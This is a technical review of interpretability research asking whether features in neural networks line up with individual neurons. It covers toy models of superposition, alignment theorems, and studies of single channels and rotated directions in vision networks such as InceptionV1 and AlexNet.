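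Replacing u and v with a and b gives an aligned code with the same activity penalty, because ReLU(t)² + ReLU(−t)² = t² and a rotation does not change the sum of squares. So once a layer can split each quantity into a positive and a negative half, the activity penalty no longer favors the aligned axes. ReLU layers can do this, so the theorem is much less informative about real networks than it first appears. Whittington and colleagues accept that their evidence for nonlinear codes is now only empirical.

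Ordinary training also differs from the theory's setting. Most training penalises weights, if anything, and seldom activity. Neurons in gated MLPs can have positive or negative activations, so the non-negativity premise does not hold for them.

The usual way to encourage sparse activity is to penalise the sum of absolute activities. Without a non-negativity constraint, this slightly favours mixing in the first example, where the average penalty is 1 for the aligned code and 0.94 for the rotated one. If only one factor is present at a time, it favours alignment, because a factor of strength 1 has a penalty of 1 on its own axis and 1.41 when spread equally over two. Whether such a penalty aligns features therefore depends on how often they occur together. The simulations by Whittington and colleagues are consistent with this, since a sparsity penalty did not separate their evenly distributed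 factors but did separate six mutually exclusive categories.

### How rare features come to share neurons

The toy models of Elhage and colleagues also turn on how often features occur together, but there rarity leads to mixing. The input x lists the strengths of n features. Each is zero with some probability, called the sparsity, and otherwise lies between 0 and 1. The network compresses x into m hidden numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to reconstruct it. The basic version has no nonlinearity on the hidden layer:

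h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

The other version adds one:

h = ReLU(Wx), x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Column i of W is the direction of feature i. Training minimises Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. In the basic version, the hidden axes are arbitrary because the output depends on W only through WᵀW, and rotating the hidden layer leaves WᵀW unchanged. Adding a ReLU to the hidden layer makes the axes privileged.

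The smallest case shows why sparsity favours sharing. A network with one hidden number and no hidden ReLU can handle two equally important features in two ways. It can store the first feature exactly and always guess the average for the second, or it can store h = x₁ − x₂ and read the features out as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h), which is exact unless both are present. If both are always present, storing only one feature gives a mean squared error of 1/12 and sharing gives 1/3. If each is present one time in ten, storing only one gives about 0.031 and sharing about 0.003. In Elhage and colleagues' five-feature network at 80% sparsity, the four most important features formed two such opposite pairs and the network dropped the fifth.

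A single neuron with a ReLU cannot use this trick, because ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is zero whenever only the second feature is present. Features can still share neurons in combination. Suppose that three features are either on or off, that feature 1 activates one neuron, feature 2 activates another, and feature 3 activates both. The next layer can tell them apart by computing

ReLU(h₁ − h₂), ReLU(h₂ − h₁) and ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1).

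These are correct as long as the features occur one at a time. If features 1 and 2 occur together, the network mistakes them for feature 3. Both neurons are polysemantic, and the arrangement pays off only if such coincidences are rare. (The toy model is more constrained than this example, since it reads features out with the same weights that wrote them.)

When Elhage and colleagues trained the version with the hidden ReLU, dense features produced monosemantic neurons. The most important features each got a neuron, and the network did not represent the rest. As features became sparser, neurons began to respond to several of them, and at intermediate sparsity both kinds of neuron were present. A privileged basis therefore did not produce alignment when features were rare enough that sharing a neuron caused few errors.

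*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) describes the same trade-off in terms of limited capacity. Each feature takes up some capacity, and the total cannot exceed the number of hidden dimensions. The paper's toy model differs from that of Elhage and colleagues, but the conditions under which a feature gets its own dimension, shares one or goes unrepresented are broadly similar in qualitative terms. This makes it less likely that the result depends on one particular set-up.

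Neither model predicts how much mixing a real network will have. The experimenter supplies the features, draws them independently and trains the network only to copy them. For a language model, nobody has a complete list of features or knows how often they occur together. Elhage and colleagues write that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

### When a hard task leaves little choice of axes

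Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, ask whether solving a difficult task forces a network to use particular axes. They compare two networks, A and B, that solve the same task. Let z_A(x) and z_B(x) be the values in one layer of each network just before the nonlinearity, given input x.

The networks are weakly aligned at that layer if a single one-to-one map E, which multiplies by a matrix and adds an offset, satisfies z_B(x) = E(z_A(x)) for every input x in the task. E can rotate and mix the coordinates in any way that loses no information. Strong alignment is a precise version of recurrence in which E only pairs up the coordinates, so that each coordinate of A equals its partner in B times a nonzero constant.

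A neuron counts as used if the task's inputs put its value on both sides of zero and the next layer gives it a nonzero weight. Let m be the smallest number of used neurons in this layer with which any network of the same architecture can reach a given loss, and let d be the width of the layer in A. The theorem requires A and B to be weakly aligned at this layer and at the next one, and no two used neurons in the same network to switch on at the same boundary. If A reaches the given loss, then

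fraction of A's axes with a match in B ≥ m/d.

For example, if a layer has 512 neurons and the task needs at least 384 of them, at least three quarters of the axes must match.

The proof for ReLU networks looks at the places where the slope changes abruptly, called kinks.

1. As the input varies and neuron j's value crosses zero, its output goes from flat to rising, or the reverse. If the neuron is used, this puts a kink in the next layer's values.
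2. The next layer of B is a one-to-one affine function of the next layer of A. Such a function cannot smooth out a kink, so B has a kink at the same inputs.
3. B can have a kink only where one of its own neurons crosses zero. So some neuron in B crosses zero at the same boundary as neuron j.
4. Both neurons' values are affine functions of z_A, and two such functions that are zero on the same plane are multiples of each other.

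For instance, if A has two neurons, its kinks lie along the lines z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 0. If B used axes rotated by 45 degrees, its kinks would lie along the diagonals, and no linear map applied to the next layer could move them. The constant in the match can be negative because ReLU(t) and ReLU(−t) both have their kink at t = 0.

Yamins and Nayebi summarise the result as "hard tasks cause privileged axes", but the theorem matches neurons in one network with neurons in another, not with features. A network is strongly aligned with an exact copy of itself no matter how many features each neuron mixes, and two independently trained networks could also share the same polysemantic neurons. Inferring that neurons line up with features because the same neurons recur across networks therefore requires a further premise. The definition of a feature that Elhage and colleagues prefer would supply it, but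 that definition already refers to neurons, so using it would mean assuming much of the conclusion.

The premises are also hard to meet, because two trained networks are almost never exactly linear images of each other. Yamins and Nayebi therefore prove a version that tolerates errors by subtracting from m/d a penalty that grows with the square of the mismatch at the two layers. The penalty also depends on a constant that they have not calculated for any standard architecture, so nobody can yet say whether the guarantee is above zero for a given pair of real networks. They point to image classifiers similar to AlexNet, an early convolutional network, which were trained from different random seeds and are close to linearly equivalent before each nonlinearity but clearly less so after it. This is encouraging because the theorem compares the values before the nonlinearity, but it does not determine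 the constant.

Yamins and Nayebi use a further theorem to try to explain why neighbouring layers would be weakly aligned at all. If two networks agree linearly at their last layer, the agreement spreads backwards one layer at a time, which they call zippering. This requires minimal networks, in which no unit duplicates the work of others, and it can fail for a set of weights that has zero volume among all possible weights. Training does not pick weights evenly, so it could in principle favour these exceptions. Yamins and Nayebi see no immediate reason to expect this but leave the question open. They credit ChatGPT-5.5-Pro with key steps of the zippering proofs and say they verified the final versions themselves.

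The ratio m/d also limits the result. If a layer has twice as many neurons as the task needs, the theorem guarantees a match for only half of them. Yamins and Nayebi suspect that the ratio is often moderate or high, because larger language models keep improving. But this shows only that extra capacity is useful somewhere in the network, and a particular layer could still have many more neurons than it needs. Yamins and Nayebi suggest measuring the ratio by narrowing or pruning layers. Even if the ratio is high, the strong result does not apply to the coordinates of the residual stream.

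### Mixing by accident

In the toy models, neurons mix features because there are fewer neurons than features. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) show in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that neurons can also mix features when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. They call this incidental polysemanticity.

Their model resembles the basic toy model but has at least as many hidden neurons (m) as features (n). Training penalises the sum of absolute hidden activities, which makes the axes special even though the hidden layer has no ReLU. Each training input contains exactly one feature.

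At the start, small random weights connect every feature to every neuron. Learning to reconstruct a feature increases each of its weights in proportion to the weight's current size, while the penalty reduces each by a fixed amount. Large weights therefore grow and small ones shrink to zero, until a single neuron represents the feature, usually the one that started with the largest weight. This process could itself explain why features align with neurons.

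Two features can have the same winning neuron. If their weights on that neuron have the same sign, the features interfere, and the larger weight eliminates the smaller. If the signs are opposite, one feature makes the neuron positive and the other makes it negative, so the ReLU on the output can separate them perfectly. The network then makes no error, so training does not push the features onto different neurons.

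Two given features start out with the same strongest neuron with probability 1/m, and their signs differ half the time. The n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features should therefore produce about n²/4m such collisions, each resulting in a polysemantic neuron. For 256 features, the estimate is 64 with 256 neurons and 4 with 4,096 neurons, sixteen times as many as necessary. Lecomte and colleagues trained networks across this range and found that the formula fitted fairly well. The estimate falls below one only above about 16,000 neurons.

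The model's weak point is its assumption that features never occur together. If both features of a colliding pair were present at equal strength, their contributions would cancel and both would vanish from the output. Training would therefore tend to separate features that often occur together. Most pairs of unrelated features probably do occur together only rarely, but the model does not show how rare this must be for its result to hold. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that the work establishes the mechanism in stylised settings and also observes it in trained models.

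*What Causes Polysemanticity?* presents accidental mixing as compatible with superposition, and a real network could contain both. The cause matters for removing the mixing, because a wider layer can end a shortage of neurons, but doubling the width only halves the expected number of accidental collisions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that observing neurons respond to several features is not enough to identify the cause. Recovering more features than there are neurons would establish that the layer holds more features than its width, which a list of neuron labels cannot do. Retraining from another random seed can test for accidental mixing, because features that share a neuron by accident should usually share neurons with different features in the new network.

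## What early studies of vision networks saw in single channels

Researchers first looked for features on the axes by studying images that strongly activate a single unit in a vision network (a neuron or a whole channel). They gathered or constructed these images and tried to describe what the images had in common. If one description fits all of them, that is some evidence that the unit carries a single feature.

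### Activation maximisation

A first-layer unit computes a weighted sum of pixels, so displaying its weights as an image shows the pattern it responds to. This doesn't work for deeper units, whose weights don't form an image because their input comes from other units. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues wanted an equivalent picture for a unit in any layer in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009).

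They considered collecting the dataset images that activate the unit most. But they would then have had to decide how many images to keep, how to combine them and which part of each one mattered. So they searched over all possible images instead:

x* = the image x that maximises h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ.

Here h(x) is the unit's value before its nonlinearity, and ρ is the average length of the dataset's images, written as vectors of pixels. Without a fixed length, the search could often raise the activation by increasing the contrast. For a first-layer unit, the solution is the unit's weight vector, rescaled to length ρ. For a deeper unit, the search starts from random pixels, computes how the activation depends on each pixel, changes the image slightly to raise the activation, rescales it to length ρ, and repeats until the activation stops rising. Erhan and colleagues called this activation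 maximisation.

"Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network" describes a search for the input image that most activates a given unit. It tests the search on two kinds of network common at the time, deep belief nets and stacked denoising autoencoders, which were trained on handwritten digits and on 12 × 12 patches of natural images. The search started from nine random images per unit, and most runs ended at roughly the same pattern. Some third-layer units trained on digits produced shapes resembling digits, and some units trained on natural images produced corners. When each unit's pattern was also fed to the other units, it mostly activated the unit it came from.

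That last check compares each native axis with the other native axes, but not with mixtures of them. With patches of 20 × 20 pixels, different starting points no longer led the search to the same pattern, and Erhan and colleagues suspected that the method had worked before only because the earlier images were so simple.

### Deconvolution and the nine strongest responses

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, traced a unit's response to a real photograph back to the pixels that caused it. Their network was an eight-layer convolutional classifier trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. To examine one activation, they set all the others in its layer to zero and ran the network backwards, in three steps per layer.

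1. Unpooling. The forward pass records which position supplied each maximum in max pooling, and the backward pass returns the value to that position.
2. Rectification. A ReLU removes negative values, since the original activations were never negative.
3. Filtering. The layer's own filters, transposed, carry the signal down to the layer below.

Zeiler and Fergus took a random subset of channels in layers 2 to 5 and displayed each channel's nine strongest responses across the ImageNet validation images. Layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours, and layer 3 to text and to textures such as mesh. Layer 4 had channels for dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 had channels for whole objects, such as keyboards, in many poses. The nine photographs for one layer 5 channel seemed to have little in common, but reconstructions of the patterns that activated it showed that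 it was responding to the grass in the background.

Choosing the channels at random made it harder to show only the readable ones. Zeiler and Fergus also tested whether the reconstructions identified the right part of the image by sliding a grey square over a photograph and recording the total activity of one channel. The activity fell sharply when the square covered the part of the photograph that appeared in the reconstruction. In one photograph of a car, the strongest channel responded to the lettering, but the network's classification depended most on the wheel. A clear label for a channel therefore does not show how much the network's answer depends on that channel.

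*Striving for Simplicity* (2014) reports that the method also failed to produce recognisable structure in the higher layers of a network without max pooling, where there are no recorded maxima to guide the reconstruction. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) makes the more general criticism that the people interpreting such pictures were usually the ones who had invented the method.

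### Object detectors in a network trained on scenes

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, paid online workers to interpret single channels. They compared two networks with the same architecture. One learned to classify objects in ImageNet, and the other learned to sort 2.4 million photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. The second network received no labels for the objects in the photographs.

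"Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs" first measured which part of an image each unit responded to. The study took the images that activated a unit most and made about 5,000 copies of each, with a small random patch covering a different place in each copy, then recorded how much the activation changed. Averaging the results over these images gave the size and shape of the region the unit responded to. In the last convolutional stage of the scene network, this region was about 72 pixels across, although the architecture allowed up to 195.

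The workers then saw the 60 images that activated a unit most, cropped to the relevant region. They named the common theme, marked images that did not fit it, and assigned the theme to one of six levels, from simple colours to whole scenes. Three images that the unit responded to very negatively were used to check that the workers were paying attention. In each layer, about 60% of units had a theme that fitted more than 75% of their images. In the last convolutional stage of the scene network, 141 of the 256 units detected objects.

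Object detectors are useful for recognising scenes. Zhou and colleagues removed as much as they could from photographs of bedrooms while the network still classified them correctly, and the bed remained in 87% of the photographs. The number of units that detected an object correlated more strongly with how well the object distinguished scenes (0.84) than with how common it was (0.54).

This is better evidence of alignment than the earlier studies offered, because outsiders chose the labels without a fixed list. Zhou and colleagues also tested the object units on 8,220 photographs in which people had outlined every object, and the active regions of many units matched the outlines well. But the standard for a readable unit was lenient. A unit could pass with more than a dozen of its 60 images off the theme, which leaves room for a second feature. Some objects also had several units. Fifteen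 units detected buildings, nine detected people and six detected lamps, each a different type of lamp. Whether the six lamp units are copies of one feature or detect six finer features depends on how one defines a feature.

### Feature visualisation as an algorithm

*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced two open-source tools. One displayed a network's activations live while the user moved objects in front of a webcam, so users could test their guesses about a unit. The other used an earlier technique, activation maximisation, with new ways of keeping the images recognisable.

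Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, described the optimisation approach in the form that later work adopted. Let a(p) be the activation vector at position p of a layer, and a_z(p) the value of channel z there. One chooses an objective f(x) for the image x:

- for a neuron at one position, f = a_z(p);
- for a channel, f = Σₚ a_z(p), the sum over all positions;
- for an arbitrary direction v, f = Σₚ v · a(p).

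The third formula includes the second, since a channel is the direction with a 1 in one entry and zeros elsewhere. *Feature Visualization* blends pairs of channels with an objective of this kind, a weighted sum of the two channel objectives. The algorithm starts from random noise and repeats the step

x ← x + η ∇f(x),

where ∇f(x) lists how f changes with each pixel and η sets the size of the step. It works equally well on a channel and on a rotated mixture of channels, and returns a picture either way. So a picture alone is not evidence that the direction is special.

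Without further constraints, the result is mostly noise, with fine patterns that activate the unit strongly but do not occur in photographs. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert do not fully understand why these patterns appear, but they trace part of the problem to pooling and to convolutions that skip pixels, both of which create a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. They distinguish three kinds of regularisation, meaning constraints that suppress such patterns.

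One way to reduce noise in an image optimised to activate a unit is to penalise rapid variation between neighbouring pixels, though this also discourages real edges. Another is to require the image to keep activating the unit after small random changes, which noise rarely does. At each of its 2,560 optimisation steps, "Feature Visualization" shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again. A third way is to search only among images that a separate model has learned to generate. These look the most realistic, but it may be unclear which details come from the unit and which from the image model.

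A single optimised image can also suggest too narrow a description of a unit. One InceptionV1 unit produced an image that looked like the top of a dog's head. When the researchers optimised several images at once and rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes, so fur texture was the best description. Photographs supported this, including one of a spoon with a similar texture and colour.

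### Seven tests of a curve detector

Starting in 2018, a team mostly at the AI company OpenAI studied InceptionV1 channel by channel and published the results in 2020 and 2021 as a series of articles called Circuits. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) sorts the neurons of the first five layers into groups, such as edge detectors and texture detectors. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) claims that features correspond to directions in activation space, and that these directions are often, but not always, individual neurons.

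Olah and colleagues' main example was a set of ten channels in an early layer, mixed3b. Each responds to curves in one orientation with a radius of around 60 pixels, and together the channels cover nearly the full circle of orientations. They listed seven tests for these channels.

| Test | Procedure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation | Optimise images to activate the channel | The images contain curves |
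| Dataset examples | Collect photographs by strength of response | Strong responses go with curves in the right orientation, moderate ones with poorer curves |
| Synthetic images | Draw curves, lines and corners to order | Strong responses only to curves near the expected orientation |
| Joint tuning | Rotate a photograph that activates one channel | As its response fades, that of the next channel rises |
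| Incoming weights | Read how earlier channels feed the detector | The weights form a method for detecting curves |
| Outgoing weights | See which later channels depend on it | Circles, spirals and curved surfaces |
| Hand-written weights | Build a detector from scratch on the same plan | It responds much like the original |

An optimised image shows what can cause a response, because the algorithm adds everything in it to raise the activation, but it does not show what usually causes one. Photographs show the usual causes, but they can mislead through correlation. For example, many of the photographs that most activate one curve channel are of clocks, which could make it look like a clock detector.

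Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, studied that channel, number 379, most closely. It is active at 11% of the places they sampled, usually weakly. Cammarata labelled more than 800 images by hand, covering responses from strongly negative to strongly positive, without seeing the activations. Almost all of the strongest responses came from curves, but strong responses are so rare that they barely show in a plot of how often each level occurs. The team therefore weighted each activation level by its frequency to estimate its contribution to the channel's average output. By that measure, clear and imperfect curves account for 55% of the average output.

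The other 45% comes from images that Cammarata labelled as having no curve, or one in the wrong orientation. The team attributes most of this to labelling errors and noise. When they visualised which features in the layer below caused the response, many of the supposedly unrelated images turned out to contain faint curves. I give this evidence less weight than the label-free tests, because the layer below consists partly of line and simpler curve detectors, so a picture built from its features will tend to show lines and curves.

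Drawn curves provide a cleaner test because the experimenter knows what each image contains. Some of them raised the channel's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Colour and filling made little difference. The channel responded more weakly to angles, and its response grew as the team rounded the corner into an arc, so it does not respond equally to every shape with the right orientation. One weakness was that changes in a curve that a person can barely see could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

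Labelling channels becomes harder one layer later. One channel there first looked like a curve detector with unexplained responses at two other angles, but photographs showed that it was responding to the tops of cups and pans seen from the side. Cammarata and colleagues use it as an example of how subjective labelling can be.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes a family of channels that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other. The Circuits team had not predicted this feature, but it makes sense as a clue to an object's boundary when the background is out of focus.

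### Reading the weights between channels

Olah argues in an essay on interpretable bases that understanding a weight requires understanding both activations it connects. Once the Circuits team had labelled channels in neighbouring layers, they could begin to interpret the weights between them.

In the curve circuit, a 5 × 5 grid of weights connects each simpler curve detector to each later one. Where the two have the same orientation, the positive weights lie along the shape of the curve, so the later channel responds when the earlier one finds a matching piece of curve at each point. Where the orientations are opposed, the weights are negative. Some of these grids are approximate because they combine two successive convolutions and ignore the ReLU between them. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues set the weights of a small network by hand to follow this pattern. Its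 curve channels responded to drawn curves much as InceptionV1's do, across a range of radii and orientations. Of the seven tests, this is the strongest evidence that the weights were understood correctly, since a misunderstanding would probably have produced a detector that behaved differently.

A later layer, mixed4c, has a car detector. It receives positive input from window channels at the top of its field of view and from wheel channels at the bottom. To see how much this reading depends on the axes, suppose that there is one window channel, a, and one wheel channel, b, and that the car detector gives a weight of 1 to a at the top and to b at the bottom. Now describe the same two channels on axes turned by 45 degrees, with u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (b − a)/√2. The car detector's weights become

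| Position | Weight on u | Weight on v |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Bottom | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The computation is identical, but nobody would see a car in these numbers without first working out what u and v mean.

Olah and colleagues found larger structures in the same way. Over several layers, one set of channels detects dog heads facing left and a mirrored set detects those facing right. Each set inhibits the other, and a later channel responds to both. This separation surprised them because a channel that responded to any jumble of fur, eyes and snout would have been easier to build.

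The car circuit also shows a limit of studying single channels. In the next layer, no channel detects only cars. The network spreads the car feature over several channels that mostly detect other things, especially dogs. Olah and colleagues took this as evidence that the mixing is in some sense deliberate, because the network had a pure car channel and then combined it with others. They explained it as superposition, which works here as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together. The weights show that the features are mixed but not why, and the sharing could also be accidental.

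Unit 55 of layer mixed4e responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The optimised images show whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, which have nothing obvious in common. Units like this make the weights hard to interpret. If two connected neurons each respond to five features, the weight between them stands for 25 possible relations between features. This was a serious obstacle for the project. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) later re-examined the same early layers with sparse autoencoders.

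### Human tests across vision models

InceptionV1 was about five years old when the Circuits articles appeared, and its channels may have been unusually easy to interpret. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) compares nine vision networks in a large experiment with human participants, using the two most common methods of explaining units. Neither larger models nor larger training sets made units easier to understand. The newest models seemed even harder to interpret than older ones.

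This counts against the hope that better networks will have neurons that are easier to interpret. It does not show that features in newer networks lie further from the axes, because a unit could carry exactly one feature and still score badly if people do not recognise that feature.

### What the strongest examples leave out

*Don't trust your eyes* (2023) challenges the reliability of feature visualisations. It is easy to construct a unit for which they would fail. Let c(x) be the strength of a curve, between 0 and 2, and let n(x) measure some artificial pattern that never exceeds 5 in a photograph. Define

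h(x) = c(x) + 10 · ReLU(n(x) − 5).

The second term is zero on every photograph, so h is a perfect curve detector there. But an optimiser that isn't restricted to photographs can raise h much further by increasing n, and it will then produce a picture of the artificial pattern. Regularisation makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Looking at photographs as well would expose this failure, which is one reason the Circuits team relied on several tests.

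Photographs have the opposite problem when researchers look only at the strongest responses. Suppose a unit responds to cats with a strength of up to 1 and to cars with a strength of up to 0.4. In any large collection, its top 60 images will all be cats, even if cars activate the unit more often. The hand-labelling of channel 379 avoided this by sampling images from every level of activation. But studying that one family of ten channels took months, so nobody has hand-labelled a whole network this way.

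Top images can even make a rotated axis look meaningful. In the two-number layer that represents curvature and redness, the mixed coordinate u is highest for lines that are both curved and red, and it responds half as strongly to images with only one of these properties. Suppose that each property is present, at full strength, in one image out of a hundred, independently of the other. A collection of 200,000 images then contains about 20 with both properties and roughly 200 times as many with only one. A display of the top nine images would show only red curves, so anyone looking at it would label u a detector of red curves.

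A random direction in a real layer mixes hundreds of channels rather than two, so its top images should be harder to label. Most of these studies looked only at pictures of native units, which cannot show how much harder. *Feature Visualization* reports that random directions often seem interpretable, though less often than native ones, but it gives no counts, and the random directions it displays are hand-picked. It also cites two earlier studies with differing results. Szegedy and colleagues found random directions just as meaningful as native ones, while Bau, Zhou and colleagues found the native ones interpretable more often.

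## Rotating or removing channels in vision networks

To find out whether channels are special, one has to compare them with other directions in the same layer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, made this comparison early and concluded that single units were no more meaningful than random directions. Let φ(x) be a layer's activation vector for image x. For each unit i, they searched a set of held-out images for the ones that maximise

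φ(x) · eᵢ,

where eᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. They then replaced eᵢ with a random direction v and searched again.

In both a network trained on handwritten digits and AlexNet, the images for a random direction seemed to share a theme as often as the images for a single unit. For example, one random direction in the digit network picked out a row of 2s, and they labelled that direction as sensitive to a loop at the lower left. They took such results as a sign that the meaning lies in the whole space of activations and not in individual units.

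The study's weakness is that it relies on judgement by eye, with no score and no rule for when a row of images fails. The labels were also flexible, and a label containing "or" can easily describe a mixture of features. One unit was labelled "upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke", and one random direction "upper straight stroke, or lower round stroke". The search also covers only the inputs that produce the strongest responses, which can make even a rotated axis look meaningful, as the curvature and redness example showed. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not explain how a layer behaves on the rest of its inputs.

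### Scoring channels against labelled concepts

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced this judgement with a score. Its dataset, Broden, combines five collections of labelled images and covers 1,197 concepts: scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. For most concepts, the labels mark the exact pixels. A channel k gets its score in four steps.

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the channel's activation at each position.
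2. Find the threshold that the activation exceeds at 0.5% of all positions in the dataset.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the annotations and mark the pixels above the threshold. Call the marked region M(x).
4. Compare M(x) with the region L(x) that people labelled with a given concept.

The comparison uses intersection over union:

IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|,

where the bars count pixels and the sums run over the images that have labels of the relevant kind. The score is 1 if the two regions always coincide and 0 if they never overlap. A channel counts as a detector if its best score exceeds 0.04, and it takes the name of the concept that gave that score. The layer's own score is the number of different concepts its channels detect, called unique detectors, so six lamp channels count only once.

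The strictness of the 0.04 cut-off depends on the size of the concept. Suppose that a channel is active on 0.5% of the pixels. If the concept also covers 0.5%, the channel passes when about 8% of its active area falls on the concept. If the concept covers 5%, the channel needs about 42%. In both cases, a "detector" can respond mostly to other things. If the concept covers 20%, no such channel can pass, because even one that is active only on the concept scores 0.5/20 = 0.025. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

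Online workers also checked the labels. They saw the 15 image patches that most strongly activated a channel and said whether a phrase described most of them. In conv5, the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, 194 of the 256 channels had a human-written description that the workers accepted. A second group rated these 194 channels and accepted 91% of the human descriptions and 71% of the automatic labels. In the first layer, workers accepted 82% of the human descriptions but only 37% of the automatic labels, because Broden has few words for what such early channels detect.

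Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) break these results down further in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*. In conv5, the highest layer, workers accepted 75% of the automatic labels for object channels but only 39% for texture channels, so the object labels in that layer are fairly reliable. But the workers rated only native channels, so the check does not show that people would find rotated directions less meaningful.

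### The rotation test

Bau and colleagues used the score to compare two explanations for interpretable channels. The first is that most directions in the layer match some concept, so the channels do too. The second is that few directions match a concept, and training lines up the concepts with the channels. If the first is right, rotating the axes should change which concepts they match but not how many.

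They tested this on conv5 of an AlexNet that had learned to classify scenes from the Places collection. Let f(x) be the activation vector in conv5 and g the rest of the network, so that the output is g(f(x)). They drew a random 256 × 256 rotation Q and scored the coordinates of

r = Qf(x)

in place of the channels. A network that receives r can undo the rotation before doing anything else:

g(Qᵀr) = g(QᵀQf(x)) = g(f(x)).

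The output is the same for every image, so the rotation can't have destroyed any information the network uses. It changes only the directions the researchers score.

The rotated axes had 80% fewer unique detectors than the channels. Bau and colleagues also tried partial rotations Qᵅ, which turn the axes from their original position (α = 0) towards the full rotation (α = 1). The number of unique detectors decreased as the rotation grew. Zhou and colleagues later repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on a newer version of Places and the other on ImageNet. The number of unique detectors fell in both networks, and it fell further in the Places network, which had started with more detectors.

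These results are evidence that many channels in these networks align with features, which the architecture alone does not guarantee. Many channels match concepts that people can name, and a channel is far more likely to do so than a random direction.

Training affects how many unique detectors a network has. When Bau and colleagues added batch normalisation to the Places network, its accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%, but it had considerably fewer unique detectors. They suggest that equalising the scales of the channels lets the axes rotate more easily during training. This is only a guess, but the result shows that accuracy is a poor guide to how well channels line up with features.

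### How both studies can be right about what they measured

The strongest responses can look consistent even when the weaker ones do not. In Zhou and colleagues' rotated layer, the top images for one direction all seemed to show heads. Its IoU was still lower than that of the best head channel in the original layer, because IoU is computed over the whole dataset.

The curvature and redness example shows how this happens. As before, each property is present at full strength in one image in a hundred, independently of the other. For simplicity, each image is a single pixel, and small random differences break ties. On the native axis a, the top 0.5% of responses all come from curved lines, which gives an IoU of 0.5 with "curved". On the rotated axis u, the strongest responses come from lines that are both red and curved, but these appear in only one image in 10,000. The rest of the top 0.5%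 is about half grey curves and half straight red lines, so the IoU with "curved" falls to about 0.2.

Szegedy and colleagues may therefore have been right that the top images for random directions look coherent, but a layer's axes could still have a special relation to its features. The choice of layer could also explain part of the disagreement, since Szegedy and colleagues discuss the last feature layer, whereas Bau and colleagues tested conv5. The training data probably does not explain it, because the number of detectors also fell in the ImageNet network.

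### Which rotations later layers can undo

The rotation test includes a step that undoes the rotation, so the network's function does not change. Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a network could learn to work without that step. They froze AlexNet up to the pooling layer after conv5, rotated the pooled values at random, and retrained the remaining layers from scratch. Accuracy was 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% when they retrained the same layers without it. The original network's accuracy was 50.3%.

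Brown and colleagues got the opposite result in the experiment described earlier, in which they rotated a layer's values just before the ReLU. Even when they rotated and froze only one layer, retraining the others did not restore the accuracy. The rotation did more damage in deeper layers and relatively little in the first few.

The symmetry argument predicts this difference, since the pooled values go straight into a full weight matrix, whereas Brown and colleagues rotated before the ReLU. Experiments on rotated activations are therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the rotation came before or after the nonlinearity.

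In that small classifier, rotation did about as much harm as random filters, so most of the benefit of training a layer depended on how its outputs lined up with the ReLU's axes. This is strong evidence that the axes are privileged in practice as well as in theory, but it does not show that each neuron represents one feature.

### Whether separately trained networks reach one basis

If only certain axes work well, one might expect every training run to find the same ones. Brown and colleagues tested this with ResNet-20, a small residual network, and versions of it up to 32 times as wide. They trained pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training images. For each layer they then looked for the one-to-one pairing of neurons that maximises

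Σᵢ Cov(Xᵢ, Y_p(i)),

where Xᵢ is the activity of neuron i in one network and p(i) is its partner in the other. On their scale, a value near 1 would mean that the two networks have the same axes, apart from the order of the neurons.

The match stayed far below 1 and hardly changed with width. Two trained networks matched less well than two untrained ones at all but the narrowest widths. Training therefore seems to make the axes of different networks less alike.

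Brown and colleagues conclude that wide networks tolerate noise well, which makes their neurons look more alike than they are. Earlier researchers had paired up the neurons of two wide networks, averaged the weights, and found that the resulting network was almost as accurate as the originals. This seemed to show that wide networks differ in little more than the order of their neurons. But Brown and colleagues found that averaging also works better in wider networks without this pairing, and that wider networks lose less accuracy when averaged with a random network.

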